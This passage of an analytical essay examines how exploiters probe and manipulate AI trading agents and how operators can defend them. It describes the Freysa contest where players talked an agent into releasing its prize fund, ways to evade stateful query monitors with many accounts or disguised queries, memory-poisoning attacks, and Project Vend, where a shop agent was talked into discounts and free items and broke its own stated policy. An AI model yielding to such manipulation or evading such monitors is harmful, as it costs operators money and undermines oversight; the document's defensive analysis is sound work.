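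The exploiter can get around this by changing the offer. If the operator skips the first step and puts the customer's whole message through the function, an extra comma produces a new number, and 100 different wordings again give the exploiter an 87% chance. If the function uses only the terms, the exploiter can offer $70.01 and then $70.02, or vary the quantity and delivery date. Ten quantities and ten dates make 100 different offers. The operator can round prices to the nearest dollar and leave out the date, but can't leave out everything that matters to an honest customer. A language model that extracts the terms may also read them differently when the wording changes.

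Leaving details out of the function's input can make the agent easier to predict. Suppose a keyed agent plays rock-paper-scissors and its function receives only the request for a game. It will play the same move in every session, so the exploiter wins every game after the first. If the operator adds the time to the nearest minute, the move changes every minute. But if he also adds the time for purchases, the exploiter can repeat the same offer every minute and get a new answer. Each detail that the operator adds to keep the exploiter from using what he learned in an earlier session also gives the exploiter another way to try again.

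A keyed agent also repeats its mistakes. Suppose an exploiter wants 50 acceptances and each offer costs him $0.10. Against an agent that decides randomly each time and accepts 2% of offers, he needs 2,500 offers on average, which cost $250. Against a keyed agent, he needs about 50 different offers to find one that works, and he can then repeat it 49 times. That makes about 99 offers, which cost $9.90. Changing the key every day would stop him from reusing the same offer the next day, but it would also give every refused offer a new chance.

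If a thousand copies share one key, an offer that works on one of them works on all of them. If each copy has its own key, the exploiter can make all thousand the same offer and expect about 20 to accept. He can then return to those 20 as often as he likes.

The key hides only the random draw, so it doesn't help an agent that accepts a bad offer every time, and it can't keep a reservation price secret. For example, the operator could use the key to pick a hidden minimum between $80 and $90 for each item and have the agent accept any offer above it. Small changes in price would then no longer produce unrelated answers, but a buyer who started at $80 and raised his offer by a dollar each time would find the minimum to within a dollar in at most 11 offers.

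### Comparing the three policies

The table compares a public deterministic policy, which anyone with a copy can reproduce, with a keyed deterministic one and a freshly random one. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploiter doesn't know at first which move to expect. In the purchase, each new offer has a 2% chance of being one the agent accepts. A replay is an exact repetition in a new session. The last column assumes that the exploiter hasn't probed a copy first.

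| Situation and policy | Offline probing | 100 replays | Single live encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, public deterministic | Reveals the next move | Wins every game after the first | Breaks even on average |
| Rock-paper-scissors, keyed deterministic | Reveals only the odds | Wins every game after the first | Breaks even on average |
| Rock-paper-scissors, freshly random | Reveals only the odds | Breaks even on average | Breaks even on average |
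| Purchase, public deterministic | Finds an offer that always works after about 50 questions | All succeed or all fail | 2% chance |
| Purchase, keyed deterministic | Reveals only that 2% of offers work | All succeed or all fail | 2% chance |
| Purchase, freshly random | Reveals only that each offer works 2% of the time | 87% chance of at least one acceptance | 2% chance |

An exploiter who meets the agent once and has no copy does equally well against all three policies. With a copy, he gains most against the public deterministic policy, because he can know before the meeting which move to play or offer to make.

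In purchases, a hard limit such as never selling below cost removes this weakness for the offers it blocks. A public rule is then the best of the three because honest customers can check it too. A key is more useful when no simple rule can make the right decision every time.

One shop might use all three policies. It could publish a fixed rule for refunds so customers know what to expect. It could use a key and the order number to decide which returned parcels to open, so a customer who cancels a return and registers it again doesn't get a second chance to avoid inspection. It should generate passwords from fresh randomness, since creating a new password doesn't give anyone another chance to guess an old one.

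## Making probing expensive or unreliable

At the invented prices used earlier, comparing every pair among a hundred goods costs $26.73, and searching for a bargaining strategy costs $48. An operator, or the company that provides the model, could raise these costs by charging for questions, limiting how many each customer can ask, or closing the accounts of those who ask suspicious ones. The operator could also make the answers less useful by deploying an agent that behaves differently from any copy the exploiter can get.

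### The Freysa contest

In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa invited strangers to talk it into giving away money. Freysa controlled a prize fund and was instructed never to release it. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a maximum of $4,500. The developers put 70% of the fees into the fund, which had started at $3,000 according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*. The contest opened on 22 November, according to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* (2024). About a week later, after 195 people had sent 482 messages, one participant persuaded Freysa to hand over $47,316.05. The last message cost about $450.

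A fee discourages a player only if it is large compared with what he might win. The first message was worth sending if it had more than a 0.33% chance of working, since it cost $10 and the prize was $3,000. By the last message, this break-even chance had risen only to 0.95%. It could never have gone much higher, because the fees went into the prize. If the next message costs f, the published schedule gives

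prize = 3,000 + 0.7 × (f − 10)/0.0078 ≈ 2,103 + 90f

The prize is therefore always more than 90 times the next fee, and the break-even chance stays below about 1.1%.

Fees would probably protect an ordinary shop better than they protected Freysa, because an exploiter's fees don't usually increase what he can win. If Freysa's prize had stayed at $3,000, a player working alone would have spent that much after about 155 messages. The contest also spread the cost of the search over 195 people, who sent two or three messages each on average. Under the fee schedule, all 482 messages cost about $53,000, so one person sending them all would have lost about $5,700 even after winning the prize.

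The fees kept some people away. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the maximum fee fell to $20 in a second contest because many people had been afraid of the cost. Freysa lost that contest too, along with $12,920.08. In a third contest, with a different task and a maximum fee of $200, the developers hid the agent's instructions at first and revealed them over seven days. A player won $20,843.04.

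Charging for messages to the deployed agent also gives people a reason to practise on other models. Willison points out that anyone could read the first contest's instructions and source code, so a player could have tried messages on a similar model for a fraction of a cent each. Card, in a commentary on the contest, credits the winner with knowing what had already worked on other models.

### Fees and limits for ordinary customers

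The table shows how much a fee of ten cents per question would add to the exploiter's costs, and how long each task would take if one account could ask only 50 questions a day. It counts each turn of a negotiation as a question.

| Task | Questions | Cost without a fee | Cost with a fee | Days with one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reservation price | 7 | $0.04 | $0.74 | 1 |
| The same offer 1,000 times | 1,000 | $5.40 | $105.40 | 20 |
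| A bargaining strategy | 4,800 | $48.00 | $528.00 | 96 |
| Every pair among 100 goods | 4,950 | $26.73 | $521.73 | 99 |

The fee makes the larger searches about as expensive as the $500 search in the first worked example. It hardly affects the search for a reservation price, which can save a buyer $30 on a single item.

A shop can charge for messages to its own agent, but an exploiter can avoid that fee by questioning a copy and paying the model's provider instead. If the provider added ten cents to every question, its customers, including the shop, would pay about 20 times as much per question.

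Freysa's fee rose with every message from any player, so using a new name didn't lower it. A shop that did the same would charge honest customers more because of the exploiter's questions. If it raised each account's fee separately, the exploiter would open more accounts. The daily limit has the same weakness, since 99 accounts could compare all the pairs in one day. A limit works best when the answers soon go out of date, as with prices for bets on tomorrow's share returns.

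### Looking for series of similar questions

A provider that stores past queries can look for users who repeatedly submit nearly identical ones. Researchers developed this defence for programs that label images. An attacker can change a picture slightly, submit it, and use the answer to choose the next change, until the program mislabels a picture that still looks the same to a person.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested a monitoring system against such searches. It works in four steps:

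1. A neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists.
2. The system compares each new list with those from the same account's earlier queries and finds the 50 closest.
3. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, the provider cancels the account.
4. The attacker opens a new account and continues.

The researchers set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. They then tried to beat their own defence by disguising the queries. The most successful disguise used another neural network to redraw each image so that it kept its label but looked different to the monitoring system.

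| Search method | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the boundary between two labels, undisguised | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Estimating the best direction of change, undisguised | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| The same, with the brightness altered | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| The same, with the images redrawn | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

The disguises reduced the number of accounts but made the search fail more often, because changing an image can change the answer. An exploiter who rewords his questions to an AI agent has a similar problem, since wording affects the prices language models give.

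An attacker could instead keep using one account by sending enough unrelated queries to push the old ones out of the provider's records. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would raise the cost of one altered image from about $20 to $1,500 if the provider kept the last 10,000 queries. Storing that many queries would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per customer per month.

*Blacklight* (2020) criticises the system for clearing an account's history after each detection, which makes it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with many accounts. Blacklight instead compares every query with a database covering all accounts. At first it stopped some of the best attacks completely, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that attackers can get past it too. The 2026 paper also warns that both systems may flag harmless series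 of similar images, such as stills from a security camera.

Catching more attackers generally means flagging more honest customers. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found this at every threshold they tried on two collections of images. They also derive a limit for a simple system that rounds each query and flags any that rounds to the same value as an earlier one. When a query is a single number, such as a price, the limit is

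highest detection rate = 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β))(1 − α)

Here α is the share of honest queries that the system flags, β is the standard deviation of the gap between an attacker's query and the earlier query it is based on, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Suppose a shop rounds offers to the nearest dollar and flags 0.1% of honest offers. It can then catch at most 95.5% of the attacker's queries if β is 25 cents, and at most 38.4% if β is $1.

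Finding a reservation price takes so few questions that monitoring may come too late. In the earlier example, the exploiter offered $50, $75, $62.50, $68.75, $71.88, $70.31 and $69.53. A system that rounds offers to the nearest dollar and flags repeats would flag only the last one, when he already knows the minimum is between $68.75 and $70.31. Rounding to the nearest $5 would catch him at the fifth offer, but it would also flag an honest customer who goes from $68 to $70. Chen and colleagues' system would not catch him, because it needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything.

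### Thousands of accounts

Language model providers now face mass questioning of this kind, though mainly from competitors who want training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations.

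Closing accounts one at a time didn't stop the questioning, because new accounts replaced them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed these questions with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across many accounts, including shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. MiniMax's campaign, which involved over 13 million exchanges, was still running when Anthropic detected it.

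An exploiter who only wants to map prices is much harder to notice. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges each. At that rate, eight accounts could compare every pair among a hundred goods. The questions would also look harmless to the provider, which has no reason to care which of two kettles someone prefers. The shop would recognise questions about its own stock, but it never sees those put to a copy.

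An exploiter could also eventually get around monitoring through distillation, by training his own model to imitate a closed one. He could then question the imitation as often as he liked without the provider seeing. Hooda and colleagues cite a monitoring system that could force someone to open as many as 65 accounts to copy an image classifier, which is a nuisance but hardly prohibitive. However, the imitation may not closely reproduce the original's trading mistakes.

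### Differences between the copy and the deployed agent

Even when questions are free, an operator has some protection, because the exploiter's copy may differ from the deployed agent in ways that affect its decisions. The deployed agent may have private instructions, such as a rule against discounts on new products. It may check stock levels with a tool and refuse an offer of $70 this week because only two items are left. It may also have notes from earlier sessions, or the provider may have updated its model since the exploiter probed the copy.

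Some of these differences protect the operator for longer than others. The exploiter can gradually work out fixed instructions by comparing the deployed agent's answers with his copy's. Stock levels change every day, so what he learns about them soon becomes outdated. After a model update he has to check his results again, but the operator has to retest too, since the new version may have new weaknesses. An update may not delay a determined opponent for long. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

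Chen and colleagues measured how often images altered to fool one image classifier also fooled another. They made the images using a network with a different design from the target's but the same training data, without querying the target. When any wrong label would do, 59.1% or 73.8% of the images fooled the target, depending on the method. When they needed one particular wrong label, only 18.8% did. An exploiter's task is closer to the second case, because he needs the agent to accept a specific bad offer, not just make a mistake.

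They also tested a target trained to resist images altered on other networks. The attack's success rate at producing a particular wrong label fell to 1%, and its success rate at producing any wrong label was about the same as the target's error rate on unaltered images. But that error rate had nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%. These are old results on very small pictures, so the percentages are weak evidence about trading agents. The Go adversary also performed poorly against other programs.

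Even a low rate may be enough for the exploiter. If each strategy costs $48 to find on a copy and one in five also works on the deployed agent, he spends $240 on average to find one that works. If only one in a hundred works, he spends $4,800, far less than the roughly $44,500 that a strategy could earn from a thousand copies in the earlier bargaining example. The failed attempts may protect the operator more than the added cost does, because at that rate the exploiter has to try a hundred strategies on average on the deployed agent, and the operator can see every attempt.

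Repeated attempts won't help him against a hard limit, such as a ban on selling below cost.

An exploiter who knows how agents generally behave may also not need a copy of the particular agent. For *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aglan (2026) entered a program in a competition for agents that bargain, negotiate and persuade. The program used no language model while playing, and in bargaining it based its demands on what earlier players had earned in the same kind of game. When the researchers replayed games against three saved sets of opponents, this use of past results added between 274 and 330 points to its average bargaining rating. The gain was not measured in live play, and the program finished only 26th of 71 overall. Still, the result suggests that hiding one agent's instructions won't help much if that agent bargains like most others.

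### Models that anyone can download

The fees, limits and monitoring systems don't work on a model whose weights are public, because an exploiter can download it and question it on his own or rented computers. He pays only for the computing. He can also read the exact probability of each answer, which some providers hide. GPT-OSS-120B, which lost the most in the bargaining game, has public weights.

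Downloadable models are now good enough for many jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best of them had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

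The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for ordinary business tasks, the downloadable models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the same coding and agent work as the closed models businesses pay for.

None of this shows how many businesses use downloadable models. But a business that would have been satisfied with the best closed model of four months ago could probably use a downloadable one today, and answering customers or processing refunds rarely requires the newest model. So the share of agents that exploiters could study freely may depend more on price and convenience than on what the models can do.

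A business that uses a downloadable model can still keep its instructions and data private and monitor what customers say to the agent. It can also train the model further on its own examples and keep the new weights private. An exploiter could then download only the original model, and the extra training may or may not have removed the weakness he found there. The business can check by looking for strategies that exploit the original and trying them on its own version.

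### Honest customers and auditors

Defences against probing also affect people who have good reasons to ask many questions. Under Chen and colleagues' threshold, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary queries will trigger one false alarm on average. If false alarms occur independently, he has a 63% chance of triggering at least one and losing his account. The researchers acknowledge that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

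Auditors are even more likely to have trouble, because their questions look just like an exploiter's. Andrews and Sarkar asked 365,100 questions about share returns. A fee of ten cents per question would have added $36,510 to their costs, and with a limit of 50 questions a day, one account would have needed 20 years to ask them all. Researchers with small budgets would give up on such studies long before an exploiter who expected to earn $44,500 would.

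Higher testing costs can also weaken the trust that comes from being able to check an agent in advance. In the game where Alice lends money to Bob, Bob cheats more often when checking his robot costs her more. A shop that makes its agent expensive to test protects itself from exploiters, but also makes it easier for the agent to treat customers badly unnoticed.

A provider could exempt auditors from fees and limits, but exploiters would then pose as auditors. Anthropic says that fraudulent accounts were most commonly set up through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and it has tightened its checks on all three. Those checks may slow a student or a small research group more than a company that can buy access from a reseller.

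An operator could instead invite auditors to test the agent for free on his servers, with its real instructions. The auditors would get more reliable results than an exploiter with an imperfect copy. But customers would have to trust the operator to choose independent auditors and let them publish what they find.

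## Memory and commitments that carry across sessions

Charging for questions doesn't help once an exploiter has found a trade that works, because a stateless agent will accept it again in every new session. The money pump described at the start costs an agent $3 a round if it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. One round in each of 1,000 sessions costs it $3,000. A ledger, a record of past trades and refusals that the agent consults before accepting an offer, can end the losses much sooner.

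### What a ledger saves

Suppose ordinary software records every swap and stops trading with a customer once his offers have led the agent back to a good it held before, but with less money. Each customer can then complete one round and take $3. If the operator keeps a single record for all customers and stops the swaps after the first completed round, the agent loses $3 in total. The table assumes that an exploiter attempts 1,000 rounds.

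| Ledger | Loss if he has one account | Loss if he has 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| One for each customer | $3 | $150 |
| One shared by all sessions | $3 | $3 |

A shared ledger has to be up to date. If 200 sessions start at the same moment, each reads an empty ledger, and the agent can lose $600 before the software records the first loop. The operator can make each session wait until the previous trade is in the ledger, but honest customers will have to wait too.

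Ordinary business may also look like a pump in the ledger. Suppose a shop sells its last cable for $10 and then pays a wholesaler $12 for another. It has a cable again and is $2 poorer, perhaps only because the wholesale price rose. The operator could allow for such changes by deleting entries after a week, but an exploiter who returned every week would then take $156 a year.

With a stricter ledger, the agent would refuse any good that it likes less than one it has already given up. It would pay $1 to swap A for B, but it would then refuse C because it gave up A, which it prefers to C. The pump would stop there, leaving the agent with B even though it prefers C to B. Any rule that stops this pump has to override one of the agent's preferences, because the agent wants every swap in the circle.

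An agent with complete and transitive preferences doesn't need a record of past trades to protect it from exploitation. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if liking A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, means liking A at least as much as C. Each swap the agent accepts leaves it with goods and money that it likes at least as much as what it had before. It therefore can't end up with its original goods and less money, even if it forgets every swap. This assumes that its preferences are the same in every session, which isn't true of a language model whose choices depend on the wording of an offer or on random sampling.

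### Goods that an agent can't rank

Many ordinary preferences are incomplete. In an example from Bales, Cohen and Handfield's *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, someone has no preference between going bowling and having a picnic, and still has none after learning that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. If he had been indifferent, the higher fare would have made him prefer bowling. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) calls this kind of incompleteness a preferential gap.

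Let A+ be the picnic at the old fare, A the picnic at the new fare, and B bowling. An agent that has A+ may swap it for B and later swap B for A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a worse picnic than the one it gave up. Bales and colleagues point out that it would also pay a little to get from A back to A+, after which the exploiter can start again.

The exploiter can't count on these swaps, because the agent has no reason either to refuse or to accept them. *Money-Pump Arguments* notes that he may end up having only traded one good for another. But if a stateless agent accepts such swaps half the time, he can repeat each refused offer in a new session and complete the two swaps in four offers on average. At the earlier cost of $0.10 per offer, that comes to $0.40, so he needs a gap wide enough that a difference of more than 40 cents doesn't give the agent a preference.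 Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where an extra dollar might not decide the choice.

Thornley proposes preventing the loss with a rule that the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, the agent therefore refuses A. It has no preference between A and B, so refusing leaves it no worse off by its own standards. *On money pumps* shows more generally that behaviour can break all the standard consistency assumptions and still be safe from money pumps.

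Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it takes its later choices into account. Suppose it gives up X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. Then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

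A trading agent rarely knows all the offers in advance. If it gives up A+ for B and the bowling alley then burns down, it may have to choose between A and staying at home, both worse than A+. An operator who installs the rule should therefore add an exception that lets the agent take the best remaining option.

A stateless agent can't follow this rule because, when it has B and someone offers A, it can't tell whether it gave up A+ an hour ago or had B all along. Accepting A completes a loss only if it gave up A+ earlier. The agent could instead accept only swaps it strictly prefers, which prevents the money pump without requiring memory. But an agent holding A would then refuse B, even if it could have swapped B for A+ later, as a comment on *Why not subagents* illustrates.

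Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal version of the rule. An agent that follows it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcomes, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen also proves that an agent with such preferences can't be forced into a money pump when outcomes are certain, even if it never looks ahead. So an exploiter who profits from a preferential gap relies on the agent's arbitrary choices, and the operator can change how the agent makes those choices without changing its preferences.

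One objection is that the rule gradually gives the agent complete preferences. After it swaps A+ for B and refuses A, it behaves as if it preferred B to A. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have picked either at the start. A comment on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* replies that the agent's preferences still become complete, just at the first moment instead of gradually. The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps in designing AI agents that let people shut them down, but much less for an operator who wants his agent to stop losing money.

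### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson thinks that an agent holding B has no reason to care that it once had A+, because it can't get A+ back whatever it does. If the agent made a mistake, the mistake was to give up A+ when it could foresee that it might end up with A.

This suggests that the agent should be cautious, and avoid any choice that could turn out worse than the alternative but couldn't turn out better. Gustafsson shows that an exploiter can take advantage of this caution. Suppose the agent has A and can't rank it against B, and a dollar or two either way makes no difference. The exploiter makes these offers in order and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one:

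1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay $1.

The agent could keep A for free by refusing all four offers. But it works backwards and sees that it might accept the fourth, which would leave it with B less $1. That is worse than taking B at the third offer, and it doesn't prefer A to B, so it would accept the third. At the second offer it would then choose between B and A less $2, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $2 instead of $1, with no chance of a result it prefers. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep A.

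An agent that remembers its refusals and follows Thornley's rule doesn't have this problem. Once it has refused to pay $1 for A, it won't pay $2. If it refuses B, it won't take B less $1. It ends up with either A or B and pays nothing.

Gustafsson accepts that a rule of this kind would block the pump, but he can't see why breaking it would be irrational if the agent doesn't prefer the option the rule requires. Thornley asks instead how advanced AI agents will behave. They have a good reason to adopt a rule that never goes against their preferences and protects them from losses. An operator can install the rule for the same reason, without proving that rationality requires it. The operator also has a reason, unrelated to sunk costs, to look at past trades, because a customer who took A+ this morning and offers A this afternoon may well be running a pump.

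### Plans fixed in advance

Thornley's rule decides between options only when the agent has no preference, but Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice also applies when it has one. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to do something else. It can resist a pump that uses cyclic preferences by planning to keep A and refusing every offer.

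Gustafsson considers several versions of this idea and rejects them all. If the agent acts against what it wants at the time, he thinks it is being irrational. If it changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, that suggests something was wrong with the original ones. If the plan makes it unable to accept the later offers, the agent has bound itself, which wasn't an option in the original problem.

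These objections are about whether the agent's preferences are rational. Gustafsson distinguishes defeating a money pump from defeating the argument based on it, and an operator only needs to defeat the pump. Binding an agent to a plan is also easy when the agent is a program, because ordinary software can reject the trades the plan rules out.

A stateless agent can't remember a plan, but the operator can write one into the instructions that every session receives. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a puzzle that shows how much this can achieve. There are two identical exits on an absent-minded driver's way home. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

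If he plans to leave at every exit, he gets 0, and if he plans never to leave, he gets 1. If he instead drives on with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

His average payoff is highest, at 1.33, when p is 2/3. With a memory he would get 4, so a plan fixed in advance makes up only part of what he loses by forgetting.

He may be tempted to change the plan on the road. Under the original plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when he comes to an exit he can reason that there is a 60% chance it is the first. If he then chooses a new p for this exit and any later one, he will maximise

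0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

The answer is now 1/3. If he followed this new plan at both exits, he would average only 1, the same as if he never left the road.

Aumann, Hart and Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that this reasoning is mistaken. The driver controls only the exit he is at, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he would drive on there two-thirds of the time, leaving and driving on now both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the original plan. He does best to keep to that plan on either view.

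The driver benefits from randomness because there are only two exits. But an exploiter can repeat a bad offer until a random agent accepts it, so the operator should instruct the agent to refuse it every time. If the agent can't rank some goods, the operator can impose an order, such as A+ first, B second and A third. The agent can then trade A for B and B for A+, but never the reverse, and it doesn't need to remember anything.

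### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs tried some of these measures in a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with staff over Slack. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, and the shop's worst loss came from selling cubes for less than it had paid.

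One employee asked why the agent gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This agent could write notes and read them later, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Anthropic still lists learning and memory among the main difficulties. A note saying that discounts have ended helps only if the agent reads it before answering the next request and then follows it.

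*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's later report on the second phase, describes several changes. The agent received software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before placing an order. It also had instructions to check the cost and delivery time of a new product before quoting a price. Anthropic says that making the agent follow procedures was among the most effective changes, and compares procedures to "institutional memory". Procedures can also work for a stateless agent, because it can follow a checklist without remembering the mistake that led to it.

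Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, whose approval the shopkeeper needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both gave up the whole payment. Counting only discounts would have shown a great improvement while customers were getting the money in other ways. The chief executive turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots.

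The shop did much better in the second phase and rarely had a losing week. It's hard to tell how much of this came from the records and procedures, because Anthropic also switched to newer models and improved the instructions. The staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, and some had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee claimed that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. The agent believed him without evidence and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. A record of past discounts wouldn't have helped with either trick.

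### False memories

Memory also gives an exploiter something to tamper with. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied agents that can send cryptocurrency and keep a history of their conversations. They found that a customer can insert false instructions into this history, and the agent may later follow them while serving somebody else. If the agent shares its memory across several services, the false entry affects all of them. A stateless agent forgets such an instruction when the session ends.

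*When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, describes tests of four language models on more than 150 tasks with over 500 attacks. Even the strongest models followed false memories more than half the time. Asking users to confirm each payment didn't help much, because the agent filled in the attacker's address and the user still had to notice it. Further training reduced the attacks' success rate to about 2% on simpler tasks, but it may not work as well on complicated ones. d'Oleire Uquillas concludes that an agent should never send money based on its memory alone.

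Later research suggests that false information can do as much harm when it comes from other sources. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) gave financial advice agents false market data, such as risk scores that made speculative shares look safe. A fresh agent handled each step of a 23-step conversation and received a stored profile of the investor. With accurate data, the seven models recommended something too risky for the investor in 46% to 78% of steps, partly because they had only ten shares to choose from. False data raised this to 65% to 93%. No agent explicitly questioned the data in any of 1,563 steps.

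Most of the unsuitable recommendations came directly from the false data rather than from memory. But the stored profile held only the investor's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent recommendations. The agent chose most of these entries from fixed lists, so an attacker couldn't have hidden a sentence of instructions in the profile. The false data was also deliberately extreme, and a simple comparison with a reliable source would have caught it.

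An operator should therefore keep a ledger of trades separate from the agent's notes. Ordinary software can record completed payments and deliveries in the ledger, which the agent can read but not change. An exploiter who falsely tells the agent that he paid $100 yesterday can't easily create a bank record to match.

### Learning the wrong price

An agent with accurate records can still learn the wrong lesson from them. The people who went through a money pump in Chu and Chu's experiment learned to avoid trades that lost them money, but a seller who knows how an agent learns can set prices so that the agent learns to overpay.

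*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proves that a seller can collect almost the full value of the goods from a buyer who learns by favouring whatever has worked best on average so far. This holds even though the buyer's value changes from round to round and the seller can't see it. Many common no-regret methods work this way. A buyer's regret is how much more he would have earned by sticking to the best single strategy in hindsight, and a no-regret method makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero.

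In this invented example, an agent decides each morning whether to order from a supplier, who announces the day's price in the evening. A delivery is worth $10 to the agent on half of the days and $30 on the others. The agent orders if the average price so far is below what the delivery is worth to it that day. The supplier sets these prices:

| Days | Price | When the agent orders | Supplier's average income |
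|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | $0 | Every day | $0 |
| 51 to 100 | $20 | Every day | $1,000 |
| 101 to 110 | $230 | On the $30 days | $1,150 |

The free deliveries keep the average price below $10 until day 100, so the agent pays $20 even on days when the delivery is worth only $10. After that the average is still below $30, so the agent keeps ordering on days when the delivery is worth $30 and pays $230 each time. The supplier collects $2,150 on average, and the agent receives deliveries worth the same amount. The best fixed price, $30, would have earned the supplier $1,650.

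The agent could prevent this by refusing to order until it knows the price and never paying more than the delivery is worth, but these limits don't remove the problem completely. Braverman and colleagues also considered auctions in which bidding above one's value never helps. The seller can still earn more than the best fixed price would bring by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it over time. A buyer who values the item highly learns early that only high bids win, and keeps making them for a while after lower bids would win.

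Braverman and colleagues also found a learning method against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price. So an operator can use an agent that learns without letting sellers train it, but he needs to know how the agent learns. To find out whether sellers can train a language model that reads its own notes on past prices, he may have to test it against sellers that change their prices on purpose.

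### Spending limits outside the agent

An operator can also keep a commitment where neither the agent nor a customer can change it. Payment companies have begun building such commitments into their systems as spending mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs a mandate beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price. A user who is present approves the final basket and price instead. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, from the same month, uses payment tokens that work only for a particular seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

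A mandate makes it impossible for the agent to depart from the plan, which Gustafsson considered implausible for a person. It also works for a stateless agent, and a false memory can't raise the limit. How well it protects against a money pump depends on what it limits. With a limit of $50 per payment, every $1 swap in the pump is allowed, and the agent can still lose $3,000. A total limit of $50 a month caps the agent's losses at that amount.

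A monthly total requires a record of what the agent has already spent. The bank or card company should keep that record, because rewinding the agent could erase a record it kept itself.

An agent with a mandate can still overpay. If the user allows up to $100 for headphones that most shops sell for $70, a seller can charge $100 without breaking any condition of the mandate. A seller who can read the mandate before quoting a price learns the most the user will pay without asking any questions. The user's agent should collect quotes before it reveals the limit.

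Spending mandates also don't cover losses that involve no payment. An agent that swaps A+ for B and B for A never spends anything, and the shopkeeper in Anthropic's office could have given away a tungsten cube without breaking a spending limit. To prevent such losses, the operator has to limit what the agent can give up as well as what it can pay, and count discounts, refunds, store credits and free items towards the same total.

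## Shared reputation and warnings between agents

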